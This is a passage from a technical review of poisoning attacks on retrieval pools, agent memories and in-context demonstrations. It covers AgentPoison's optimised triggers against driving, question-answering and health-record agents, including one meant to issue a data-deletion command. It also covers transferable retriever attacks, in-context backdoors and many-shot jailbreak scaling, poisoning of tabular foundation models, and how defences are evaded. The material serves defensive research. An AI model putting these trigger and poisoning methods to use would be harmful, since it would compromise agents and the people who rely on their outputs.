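The first two terms explain why a few entries can be enough. Suppose every triggered query lies within a distance r of their common centre, and every genuine stored query lies more than 3r from it. Any two triggered queries are then at most 2r apart, while a triggered query and a genuine one are more than 2r apart. The poisoned entries contain triggered queries, so they rank above every genuine entry when a triggered query arrives, and k of them fill all k demonstration slots in the prompt. The search doesn't guarantee this separation, because it optimises average distances, and the average distance to genuine entries can be large even if one cluster of them lies close by.

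The search starts with phrases that a language model generates related to the agent's task. It then replaces one token at a time, using gradients to find candidates that improve uniqueness and compactness. It favours candidates that read naturally and checks these candidates against the target term. If the attacker can't see the answering model's probabilities, the search can estimate the target term from how often the model produces the action.

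### Three agents and two success rates

Chen and colleagues tested three agents.

| Agent | Pool | Poisoned entries | Poison rate | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (driving) | About 23,000 experiences | 20 | 0.09% | Car leaves its safe path |
| ReAct (StrategyQA questions) | About 10,000 passages | 4 | 0.04% | Wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent (health records) | About 700 experiences | 2 | 0.3% | Command to delete data |

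The abstract gives a poison rate below 0.1%, which is true of the first two agents but not of EHRAgent. EHRAgent originally started with only four stored examples, and Chen and colleagues enlarged that pool because almost every attack they tried succeeded against it.

The attack on Agent-Driver added only the trigger to genuine examples in which stopping was already the recorded action, so it is clean-label. The attacks on the other agents changed the solutions.

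Retrieval counts as successful only if every retrieved entry is poisoned. Agent-Driver has a language model choose the most relevant of the retrieved experiences, so one genuine experience could defeat the attack. The results below are averages over two answering models and two retrievers. The last column gives lower bounds because prompts with a mix of poisoned and genuine entries are counted as having no poisoned ones.

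| Agent | Retrieval success | Target action after successful retrieval | End-to-end success | Amplification ratio, triggered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | At least 930 |
| ReAct | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | At least 1,600 |
| EHRAgent | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | At least 340 |

Across the three agents, Chen and colleagues report about 82% retrieval success and 63% end-to-end success. The abstract gives an average "attack success rate" above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure. For operators, the 63% is the better measure of how often the attack causes harm.

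Even the 63% figure needs careful interpretation, because any wrong or unhelpful answer from ReAct counts as a successful attack. The agent already got about 44% of questions wrong without an attack, so the attack added only about 25 points.

The EHRAgent results are also hard to interpret. In one test with Llama 3, every query retrieved only poisoned entries. The agent chose the target action 21.5% of the time, yet end-to-end success was 65.6%. BadChain, an earlier attack whose triggers are not optimised for retrieval, had the same end-to-end success with only 31.1% retrieval success. In that test, filling the prompt with poisoned entries apparently made little difference to end-to-end success.

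The evidence on retrieval is stronger. With GPT-3.5 and one retriever, removing the uniqueness term lowered ReAct's retrieval success from 65.5% to 25.5%, and removing compactness lowered it to 38.6%. Removing the target term lowered end-to-end success from 58.6% to 45.9% for ReAct but raised it from 58.3% to 83.6% for EHRAgent.

The attack lowered accuracy on queries without the trigger by an average of only 0.74%. A defender who counted how often each entry is retrieved would probably miss the poisoned ones until someone used the trigger.

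Chen and colleagues also report 62.0% retrieval success with a single poisoned entry. The agent in this test must have retrieved only one demonstration, or the test must have used a looser definition of success, because a single entry cannot meet their strict definition when the agent retrieves more than one. They describe the attack as working with one entry and a one-token trigger, but they tested these conditions separately. The single-entry test used a four-token trigger, and the one-token test, which had 79.0% retrieval success, used 32 poisoned entries.

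### Access to the embedder, the pool and the query

AgentPoison's search needs gradients from an embedder, but not necessarily the one the agent uses. Chen and colleagues report that triggers generally transferred well among five open embedders and to a closed OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002. Transfer was better between embedders with similar training.

This contrasts with the near-zero transfer of Zhong and colleagues' passages. A likely reason is that AgentPoison puts the same phrase in the query and the poisoned entry, and most embedders place texts closer together when they share a phrase. BM25 should favour such entries too, especially if the trigger contains rare words. But sharing a phrase isn't enough on its own, since BadChain's triggers averaged only 27% retrieval success.

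The attacker must also be able to write directly to the pool. *MemPoison* (2026) calls this requirement impractical for agents that outsiders can reach only through conversation. Many such agents extract and rewrite information before storing it, which can remove or change a trigger. *MemPoison* reports that earlier attacks fail against these agents and introduces one designed to survive the rewriting. The section "Agent memories as demonstration pools" covers attacks through an agent's ordinary inputs.

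Finally, someone has to put the trigger in the query. An attacker who can use the agent can type it, which is enough to do harm if the agent controls something shared, such as patient records. To affect other people's queries, the attacker has to get the trigger into them, for instance in text that those users paste.

Defences that examine or rewrite the query target this last requirement. A perplexity filter left the attack's end-to-end success at 47% for Agent-Driver and 61% for ReAct, probably because the coherence term makes triggers read naturally. Rephrasing the whole query left it at 50% and 62%. Rephrasing worked much better for EHRAgent, where end-to-end success was 17%, compared with 54–69% without a defence, and retrieval success fell to 34%. EHRAgent's trigger has only two tokens, which rephrasing may remove more easily. The paper reports the EHRAgent result in the appendix, and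 its main text covers only the two agents on which the defences did little.

Chen and colleagues also tested changes to only the trigger in the query. Inserting three random letters lowered Agent-Driver's retrieval success to 47%, while adding a word hardly changed it. ReAct's retrieval success was 85–94% after every kind of rewording, but at most 67% in the main results. These tests probably used a different set-up from the main results, so they are weak evidence that the attack still works after rewording.

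Xiang and colleagues' method of combining answers can't help when every retrieved entry is poisoned. Other defences try to keep poisoned entries out of the results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tests two such methods against gradient-based attacks and copied queries. *ProGRank* (2026) reranks passages using signals from the retriever, without further training. It also cites benchmarks in which many existing defences became less effective when attackers adapted to them.

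### Attacks with less access

Recent attacks need less information about the retriever. *TROPT* attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small using only the vectors that its interface returns. The search tries random changes to the text and keeps those that bring it closer to the average target query, so it needs no gradients. Ten passages in a collection of 8 million reached the top ten for 72–76% of unseen Harry Potter queries, both on this model and in a gradient-based attack on E5. Keeping an embedder's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can submit text and see the vectors.

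*VerTox* (2026) writes malicious passages without access to the target retriever. It trains a language model against one open retriever, SimLM, and then uses the resulting passages against others. On BGE-base, their average success rate across eight datasets was 74–82%, compared with 0% for HotFlip passages. They also worked against Cohere's closed embedding model. Simply prompting an 8-billion-parameter model to write the passages achieved 54% on BGE-base. Readable text may transfer better because retrievers represent its meaning in broadly similar ways, while strings of odd tokens rely on the peculiarities of one model. *SentAttack* (2026) also works without access to the retriever's internals. It changes whole sentences instead of single tokens, and outperformed earlier attacks on MS-MARCO.

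Other attacks rely on fewer assumptions about the rest of the system. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) considers systems that split documents into chunks and rerank the results. Its attack uses passages written to make sense on their own and to suit several versions of a question. Chunking matters less for short demonstrations, but a reranker could still remove a poisoned entry that the first retriever had returned.

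*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the strictest setting, in which the attacker doesn't know the queries, the retriever or the other documents. The attacker wants to hide a document rather than promote one, and so has a language model generate likely queries, then uses a surrogate model to find ten tokens that move the document away from those queries.

The effect was modest. The share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell from 35.8% to 28.5% on a retriever from the same model family as the surrogate, and hardly changed on the small Qwen3 retriever.

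Li and colleagues also reversed the method to promote a document irrelevant to the queries. The share of queries that returned it in the top 50 rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. They hadn't refined the method for promotion, so a refined version might do better. But 0.60% is far below what attackers achieved when they knew the queries or even just the subject.

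## How many poisoned examples in the context change a prediction

A poisoned example that reaches the prompt may not change the answer, and the number needed depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to change the rule the model follows for a whole task needs enough poisoned examples to outweigh the genuine ones. But a single false example may be enough to produce a false answer to one input if it matches that input closely.

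### Demonstrations as evidence

One account of in-context learning treats it as Bayesian inference. The model begins with some preference among possible tasks, and each demonstration shifts the odds towards the tasks that make its answer more probable. Write θ₁ for the true task, θ₂ for the attacker's, and x_i and y_i for the input and answer of demonstration i. The odds in favour of the attacker's task after k demonstrations are

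$$\frac{P(\theta_2 \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)}{P(\theta_1 \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)} = \frac{P(\theta_2)}{P(\theta_1)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_2)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_1)}$$

Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled film reviews, and the model's prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the true task. Under the true task, a review has the correct label with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1.

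If an attacker wants the model to reverse every label, each falsely labelled review multiplies the odds of reversal by 9, and each correctly labelled review divides them by 9. If the attacker instead wants the model to answer "negative" only when a review contains a trigger, each positive review with the trigger and a "negative" label multiplies the odds of the trigger rule by 9. Ordinary reviews leave these odds unchanged because they fit the true task and the trigger rule equally well.

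| Poisoned examples among eight | Probability of the reversal rule | Probability of the trigger rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 53 million | 8% |
| 2 | 1 in 656,000 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 in 8,100 | 88% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

The starting odds and the 0.9 are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. Clean examples protect only against rules they contradict. An attacker who wants to reverse the task must poison most of the examples in the prompt, but a backdoor can work with two or three because the other five or six don't contradict it.

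### ICLShield's bound

*ICLShield* uses the same reasoning to derive an upper limit on the success of a backdoor attack. It assumes that only the true task and the attacker's task compete, and it calls the odds in favour of the true task the concept preference ratio, R. For m poisoned examples with triggered inputs x̂ and target label y_t, and n clean examples with inputs x and correct labels y,

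$$P(\text{attacker's answer}) \le \frac{1}{R + 1}, \qquad R = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \left( \frac{P(y_t \mid \hat{x}, \theta_1)}{P(y_t \mid \hat{x}, \theta_2)} \right)^{m} \left( \frac{P(y \mid x, \theta_1)}{P(y \mid x, \theta_2)} \right)^{n}$$

In the trigger example, R is about 11 with one poisoned example, 1.2 with two and 0.14 with three, which gives limits of 8%, 45% and 88%.

Operators can't use the formula to calculate a safe number of poisoned examples, because nobody knows these probabilities for a real model. Its assumptions also conflict. The derivation assumes that the true task always gives the correct answer to a triggered input. If this also holds for the demonstrations, a false label is impossible under the true task, so one falsely labelled example reduces R to zero and raises the limit to 100%. The proof also treats the probabilities of the two tasks as independent,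 although they must add up to 1 if no other task is possible. Finally, R depends only on the demonstrations, so the true success rate could exceed the limit if the trigger in the query is itself evidence for the attacker's task.

The formula is more useful for predicting the direction in which extra examples shift the prediction. More poisoned examples should help the attacker, and more clean ones should help the defender if the true task predicts their labels better than the attacker's task does. With a perfect backdoor, as in the worked example, both tasks would predict those labels equally well, so extra clean examples would have no effect. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether they help in practice.

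### A trigger with correct labels

This theory does not easily explain ICLAttack, the backdoor from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, because the attack uses no false labels. The attacker controls the whole prompt and adds a trigger sentence to some of the negative reviews. A "negative" label on a negative review is equally probable under the true task and the trigger rule, so in the worked example these reviews would not change the odds.

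A model could still learn from the coincidence if five reviews contain the same sentence and all five are negative. If the sentence had nothing to do with sentiment and half of all reviews were negative, the chance of this would be only 1 in 32. ICLShield's formula doesn't account for this kind of evidence because it depends only on how probable each label is for its input.

ICLAttack's success rate is how often the model gives the target label to inputs that contain the trigger and whose true label is different. On SST-2, the rate rose quickly with the number of poisoned examples and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. A second version uses the wording of the template around each example as the trigger. Its success rate was above 80% even with the fewest poisoned examples and approached 100% as more were added. However, this version also changes the template around the user's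 query, which an attacker who can write only to the pool could not do.

The position of the trigger mattered as much as the number of poisoned examples. With OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger came at the end of the examples and the query, 36.2% when it came at the beginning, and 19.8% when its position was random. The main results don't include a success rate for triggered queries with an unpoisoned prompt, so they don't show how many answers the trigger sentence would change on its own.

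Newer models resisted the attack much better in *ICLShield*'s tests. The last column below shows the effect of the paper's defence, which adds clean examples to the poisoned prompt. Half of them are those most similar to the poisoned demonstrations, and half are those the model labels correctly with the most confidence.

| Model | ASR on SST-2 | ASR with added clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 92.2% | 36.0% |
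| OPT-6.7B | 99.8% | 30.4% |
| OPT-66B | 100.0% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.3% | 33.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 47.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% |

Some of the attack's successes against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-3.5 mislabelled 4.7% of reviews without the trigger, so the attack may have added only about two percentage points. Results from 2022 models, where a backdoor needed about five correctly labelled examples, are therefore a poor guide to current models, although an attack with false labels would give a model stronger evidence.

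The last column supports the idea that clean examples counteract a backdoor. Careful selection accounted for only part of the effect. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, randomly chosen clean examples were about nine points less effective than the full method.

The defence also lowers clean accuracy. On AG's News, it fell by 5.5 to 17 points on the four older models tested, and on SST-2 it fell from 87.6% to 68.6% with OPT-66B. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* had earlier tested clean demonstrations as a defence, with much weaker results. ICLAttack's success rate went from 99.8% to 99.2% on OPT-6.7B and rose slightly on OPT-13B, where ICLShield later reduced it from 93.2% to 36.4%. How much clean examples counteract poisoned ones evidently varies.

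### Number and proportion

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, measured the effect of number and proportion on models released in 2025 and 2026. Their attack is different in kind. The examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the attack succeeds if the model then complies with another one. But the theory is the same, with a safe and a harmful mode of answering in place of two tasks. For k examples, a share r of them harmful, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

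$$\log \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda} + k \left[\, r\alpha - (1 - r)\beta \,\right]$$

where λ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, α is the average evidence from a harmful example, and β is the average counter-evidence from a benign one.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded in the text-only tests.

| Harmful examples | Benign examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.5 |
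|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 25.8% | 12.2% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 38.5% | 28.6% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 50.3% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 53.1% | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 0 | 61.7% | 46.9% | 50.5% |

Attack success rose steadily with the number of harmful examples, with no clear threshold. Two harmful examples among eight had little effect on any of the three models. Four had a clear effect, and adding four benign examples lowered success by only 0.6 to 7.5 points. In these tests, the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share of the prompt.

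The simplest form of the theory, in which every harmful example adds the same evidence, fits less well. For GPT-5.4, each of the first four examples multiplied the odds of success by about 1.36 on average, and each of the next eight by about 1.10. Zhang and colleagues account for this smaller effect with a correction for examples that repeat one another. Their model also allows for an upper limit on success, because a language model in the harmful mode might not comply with every request.

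These rates measure how often models comply, and the researchers had altered the examples to strengthen the attack. The rates therefore do not directly measure how many false labels it takes to change a classification.

### One false copy in a table

The best-controlled measurement of how many poisoned examples change a prediction comes from models for tabular data. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested TabICL and TabPFN, two models pretrained mostly on synthetic tables. Both use in-context learning, taking a set of labelled rows as context and predicting the label of a new row without further training.

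The study used 30 public datasets with two labels and only numerical features. Each context held 432 to 2,400 rows, with 2,400 in most datasets. Alparslan chose 1,480 target rows and, for each model, kept those it classified correctly without an attack, which left 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN.

In each trial, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen rows of the context with exact copies of a single target row, all given the wrong label. He then repeated the trial with the true label on the copies. The two trials differ only in that label, so any difference in the result must come from the label and not from the presence of copies.

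Alparslan also trained three ordinary classifiers on the same poisoned data: a random forest and CatBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and logistic regression, which fits one weighted sum of the features. The table gives the share of correct predictions that flipped, averaged over the datasets.

| Poisoned rows | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
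| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Correctly labeled copies made only one correct prediction wrong in the whole study. A single copy corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's.

One poisoned row in 2,400 is a poison rate of 0.04%. The model reads the whole pool, so the poisoned share of the context is also 0.04% and the amplification ratio is 1. Even without help from selection, that row flipped more than half of the predictions. A close match can therefore gain its influence from how the model processes the context, without a retriever.

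The datasets behind these averages differed widely. With both TabPFN and TabICL, one poisoned row flipped every correct prediction on a dataset of brain recordings and none on a dataset of pulsars. On another dataset, puma8NH, two rows flipped every prediction by TabPFN but only 2% of those by TabICL, which needed five rows to reach 98%.

Exact copies of the target row with the true label gave the strongest protection. Seventeen of the target rows already had at least one such copy in the context. A single poisoned row flipped none of these with either model, and five poisoned rows flipped only those with three or fewer genuine copies. This was the only setting in the study where poisoned and genuine rows matched the query equally well, and the models usually still predicted the true label.

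Alparslan also measured the attack's effect on the other test rows using AUC, a score of how well a model separates the two labels. The AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, so an operator who watched only overall performance would probably miss the attack.

### Inside TabPFN and TabICL

TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote. Its decoder, the part that produces the prediction, turns the query row into a vector q and each context row j into a vector k_j. It then gives every context row a weight and adds up the weights of the rows with each label:

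$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad P(\text{wrong label}) = \sum_{j:\; y_j = \text{wrong}} a_j$$

Here d is the length of the vectors. The model averages the weights over six such calculations and over eight versions of itself that preprocess the table differently.

This is a soft form of the nearest-neighbour voting described earlier. TabPFN gives every row some weight instead of counting only the K closest, but the exponential concentrates the weight on the closest matches. If 2,399 rows had the same score and one row scored 7 higher, that row would get about 31% of the weight, roughly 750 times the average.

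Alparslan also measured that 31% for a single poisoned row, averaged over the predictions that flipped. It isn't enough to win the vote, and the other votes changed as well.

| Share of TabPFN's vote, flipped predictions | One poisoned row | Three poisoned rows |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rows | 31% | 72% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 45% | 24% |
| Rows with the true label | 23% | 4% |

In the cases that one poisoned row flipped, genuine rows with the wrong label had 11% of the vote before the attack. Adding the poisoned row roughly quadrupled the wrong label's share. The poisoned row held more than half of the vote on its own in only 11% of these cases, compared with 87% when there were three copies.

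The nearest-neighbour certificates described earlier assume that one poisoned entry can change the gap between two labels by at most two votes. This assumption fails in TabPFN because a false row also changes how much the genuine rows count. The weights don't show whether the false row does this by changing the query's vector or those of the context rows.

The weights also allow a rough comparison with the Bayesian account. One false copy multiplied the odds of the wrong label by about 26 in the predictions that flipped and by about 17 in those that held. The predictions that held also started with less of the vote on the wrong label, 3% instead of 11%. An exact copy is strong evidence, but it doesn't always overcome a confident initial prediction.

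TabICL instead reduces the query row to a single embedding, which draws on the context rows through 12 layers of attention. A small neural network then turns that embedding into a label. The result is roughly the same as comparing the query's embedding with the average embedding of each class and choosing the class with the closest average.

Poisoning flipped some predictions even though the method uses averages over hundreds or thousands of rows, which a single row barely changes. The averages stayed almost the same, but the target row's embedding moved. In the predictions that flipped, one poisoned row turned this embedding by roughly 39 degrees towards the wrong class, and five turned it by about 60.

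Without an attack, about one of the target row's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. After one false copy, about 21 of the 25 did for predictions that flipped, and about 7 for those that held. The rule based on class averages is only an approximation, and it was wrong for about a quarter of the predictions that one row flipped.

Alparslan measured these changes but did not intervene in the models to test what caused them. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, intervened in an earlier version of TabPFN. When they made one late attention layer weigh all rows equally, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what the model would get by always choosing the most common label. This supports the idea that TabPFN depends on finding similar rows, although the newer version has a different decoder.

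### The comparison with trained models

The three trained classifiers share this weakness, so it is not specific to in-context learning. The random forest is even easier to mislead than TabPFN, probably because most of its 100 trees are trained on the false copy. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the rows, and a given row ends up in about 63% of such samples. The trees in this study kept splitting the data until every leaf held only one label, so a tree trained on the false copy will usually give the target row the false label.

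Logistic regression can't easily fit such an exception because it uses one set of weights for the whole table, and one row among 2,400 hardly affects them. One poisoned row changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.003. But logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models, with an average AUC of 0.885 compared with about 0.96 for TabICL and TabPFN. A model that can't fit small local patterns is harder to mislead with one row, but it may also miss real exceptions.

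CatBoost's predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's, but on different datasets. Ranking the datasets by vulnerability gave similar orders for TabICL and TabPFN (a rank correlation of 0.80), while CatBoost's ranking was almost unrelated to either (0.10 and 0.21). Vulnerability therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

Alparslan argues that TabICL and TabPFN reason soundly from forged evidence. They follow the label on the copy, respond more strongly to more copies, and give weight to genuine duplicates. This fits the Bayesian account but is weak evidence for it, because the trained classifiers show much the same pattern. The random forest, which is not normally described as weighing two hypotheses about the task, also followed the label, and the only predictions that one false copy did not change were those with a genuine duplicate.

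In practice, poisoning the context differs from poisoning training data mainly in timing. Poisoned training data has no effect on a classifier until the next training run, and an operator may check the data before then. TabPFN and TabICL can take their context from a table that staff or customers are still editing. Someone who submits an application and can also record past cases could add a false copy of the application to the table just before the prediction and delete it afterwards. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context used for each prediction.

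It is uncertain how far the result carries over to language models, but it agrees with the copying test by Lyu and colleagues. When the context in that test included an exact copy of the query with a false label, GPT-J usually repeated the label. In both cases one perfect match outweighed a larger number of genuine examples. The table result is more striking because it involved up to 2,399 genuine examples.

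It also suggests that a close match can be dangerous without retrieval, although retrieval could add to the danger. Some tabular systems pass only the rows nearest the query to the model. A poisoned row that exactly copies the query would always be among them. There would be fewer genuine rows alongside it, but they would be the ones most similar to the query. Alparslan leaves open whether this would raise or lower the attack's success rate.

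### Hub poisoning lowers average accuracy only slightly

Biloš and colleagues attacked whole tables instead of single predictions. In their hub poisoning attack, they flipped the labels of existing hubs, the context rows closest on average to all the others.

| Average change in accuracy, 24 datasets | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | −3.7 points | −3.3 points | −2.8 points |
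| False labels at the centre of a class | −0.2 points | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |

Mitra, a third tabular model, also appears to use a weighted vote. All three models were about 88% accurate without an attack. The accuracy losses from hub poisoning are statistically significant, and for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 they are larger than for an ordinary neural network trained on the same poisoned table. The losses from false labels at the centre of a class are too small to distinguish from zero.

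The result differs from the 53% and 65% mainly because the attacks were aimed differently. A row near the centre of the data, or hub, is fairly close to many queries but seldom the closest to any of them. TabPFNv2's attention concentrates on a handful of rows for each query, so a hub affects the prediction only when it is among them. Alparslan's false row was as close as possible to one query and almost irrelevant to the rest.

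This differs from the image-search attack described earlier, where one altered image ranked first for most captions. In that attack, the attacker could construct a point closer to the captions than any genuine image, while Biloš and colleagues only relabelled existing rows. Their study therefore doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by designing new rows to act as hubs.

### Checking for duplicates

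The exact copy is also the easiest kind of poison to find. Alparslan proposes checking the context before every prediction for rows whose features all match the query. In the experiments, this check found every poisoned row without a model or a cutoff.

It also raised a false alarm on 2% of ordinary queries on average. Most datasets had almost no false alarms, but the rate was 9% on a dataset of spam emails, 19% on one of wines and 29% on one of mammograms. An operator could reduce these by reacting only when the matching rows have different labels. On the spam and wine datasets, that would remove the false alarms. But it would miss most of the attacks, because a target row usually has no genuine duplicate with a different label from the false copy.

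An attacker could evade the check by changing one feature slightly, so that the row no longer matches but might still have almost the same effect. Alparslan did not test how far a row can move from the target before it loses its influence. The usefulness of any looser check depends on that distance.

In a pool of film reviews, searching for exact copies would catch only the crudest attack. A looser search would require the operator to choose a similarity cutoff, as grouping near-duplicates does. The operator would also have to compare the labels of the matching entries or check who added them.

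## Attacks that only influence which genuine examples are selected

An attacker might steer selection without changing any entry by deciding which records an operator loads as context, hiding some entries, or tampering with the program that scores entries. Every example the model sees is then real and correctly labelled, so a filter has no false label, odd wording or trigger to find, and any harm has to come from the combination of examples selected.

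### Borderline rows in intrusion detection

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested such an attacker on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models had to tell ordinary network traffic from attacks in two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each context held 2,000 labelled rows, half from each class, and each of five trials tested the models on 1,000 other rows.

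The attacker tries to blur the difference between the classes by filling part of the context with rows that lie close to the opposite class. For a row with features x_i and label y_i, the boundary-crowding score is the distance to the nearest row with the other label:

$$d_i = \min_{j:\; y_j \neq y_i} \| x_i - x_j \|_2$$

The attacker takes the lowest-scoring rows, an equal number from each class, and random draws fill the rest of the context. Nassiri and colleagues compared this attacker with ones who can also change rows or labels.

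| | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random context | 99.76% | 99.78% | 99.90% | 99.96% |
| Accuracy, 20% borderline rows | 99.60% | 99.70% | 99.88% | 99.92% |
| Accuracy, 20% flipped labels | 98.9% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| ASR, 10 triggered rows | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Borderline rows had no systematic effect at any of the six levels tested, from 0.5% to 20%. XGBoost, an ordinary classifier trained on the same selected rows, was also unaffected.

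The backdoor attacker adds a shared pattern to ten rows by setting chosen features to ten standard deviations above average, and labels those rows benign. ASR here is the share of attack rows with the same pattern that the model classifies as benign. With 40 such rows, ASR reached 100% for both models on CIC-IDS2017, and accuracy on ordinary rows stayed above 99.8% even when a fifth of the context carried the pattern.

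Relabelling attack rows as benign without a shared pattern did much less damage. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy was still 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.2% for TabICL at a 10% poison rate. At 20%, only TabICL's accuracy dropped sharply, and its results varied widely between trials.

XGBoost resisted the backdoor completely, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean rows, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier trained on the poisoned rows would have resisted.

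Another attacker edits the query row instead of the context, training a small neural network to imitate the target model and using its gradients to choose the edits. On N-BaIoT, the edits flipped up to 54 percentage points more of TabPFN-2.5's correct predictions than random noise of the same size, and up to 52 points more of XGBoost's. On CIC-IDS2017, large random changes made TabICL misclassify rows about as often as optimised changes did. The attacker could change every feature freely, so some edited rows may not represent traffic that anyone could send.

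### What the null result leaves open

These tasks are so easy that harm would be hard to detect. TabPFN-2.5 made about 2.4 errors per 1,000 rows with a random context and 4.0 with the most crowded one, a difference within the variation between trials. On a harder task, the same attack might have turned more of the uncertain predictions into errors.

The score may also have missed the rows that are hard to classify. Nassiri and colleagues separately measured accuracy on the 10% of test rows closest to the opposite class, and on N-BaIoT it was still at least 99.4%, so these rows were evidently not hard to classify. This may be because the researchers calculated distances before putting the features on a common scale, whereas the models receive scaled data. Without scaling, a feature with values in the millions affects the distance far more than one that runs from 0 to 1.

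Even a better measure of closeness might not find harmful rows, since some training methods deliberately seek out borderline examples for their informative labels. An attacker would do better with a score that estimates harm directly.

The attacker also had limited control, since at least 1,600 of the 2,000 rows were random and the classes stayed balanced. Someone who could choose the whole context might leave out one kind of attack traffic. N-BaIoT contains traffic from two malware families, Mirai and Gafgyt. If the context held only benign and Gafgyt rows, every row would be correct, but the model might classify Mirai traffic as benign. Nassiri and colleagues list class imbalance and selection by time, device or diversity as untested strategies, and warn against applying their result to selection attacks in general.

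These attacks should be more effective when the context is small and the attacker knows the query. Suppose 20 film reviews in a pool are equally similar to a query, 12 of them positive and eight negative. An attacker who selects the eight negative reviews gets a unanimous "negative" vote in kNN-ICL, even though every label is correct. Choosing eight of the 20 at random would produce that result about once in 126,000 tries. If the context held 2,000 examples, the attacker couldn't exclude the 12 positive reviews so easily.

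### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Vinay M.S. and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles a selection attack on a language model, although its purpose was to check their selector. They ranked genuine CoLA sentences by estimated influence and built prompts for Llama-2-7B from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The last column comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

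| Demonstrations | Highest influence | Middle | Lowest influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| 16 | 74.8% | 73.5% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| 32 | 73.0% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 73.0% |

With 8 or 16 demonstrations, the supposedly worst examples did about as well as random ones. With 32, they lowered the score by almost nine points, leaving the model barely better than with no demonstrations (63.4%). Results varied by several points between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

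The ranking comes from a small classifier rather than the model that answers, so a more direct search might find worse sets. Nguyen and Wong, who ran the answering model, found the gap of up to 16.3% mentioned earlier. But in one small test, their method took 3.5 hours, while the classifier method of Vinay M.S. and colleagues took ten minutes. An attacker with a copy of the pool could therefore rank it quickly.

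Qiu and colleagues' correctly labelled reviews, edited to reverse their sentiment, caused larger losses. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 66.0% when these reviews filled the prompt and 95.1% when neutral factual sentences replaced them, so relevant, correct examples did more harm than irrelevant ones. Accuracy was still 96.6% with half of the reviews edited and 90.9% with three quarters edited, so most of the loss came only when edited reviews filled nearly the whole prompt.

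In two other tasks, the edits left the answers unchanged. Edits to the logic problems added distracting facts and reordered the premises, and edits to the arithmetic problems added irrelevant numbers. The table shows accuracy on the harder problems of each kind.

| Task | Model | Ordinary demonstrations | All demonstrations edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Logic | Qwen2.5-14B | 74.5% | 67.6% |
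| Logic | Gemma-4-31B | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Logic | Qwen3.5-27B | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2-7B | 50.5% | 28.2% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2-70B | 53.4% | 55.9% |

The harm comes from a mismatch between the demonstrations and the query, not from the edited examples themselves. When the queries were also reviews with reversed sentiment, Qwen2.5-32B got 37.3% right with ordinary demonstrations and 99.2% with edited ones. An attacker who steers selection would therefore look for correct examples that don't match the query.

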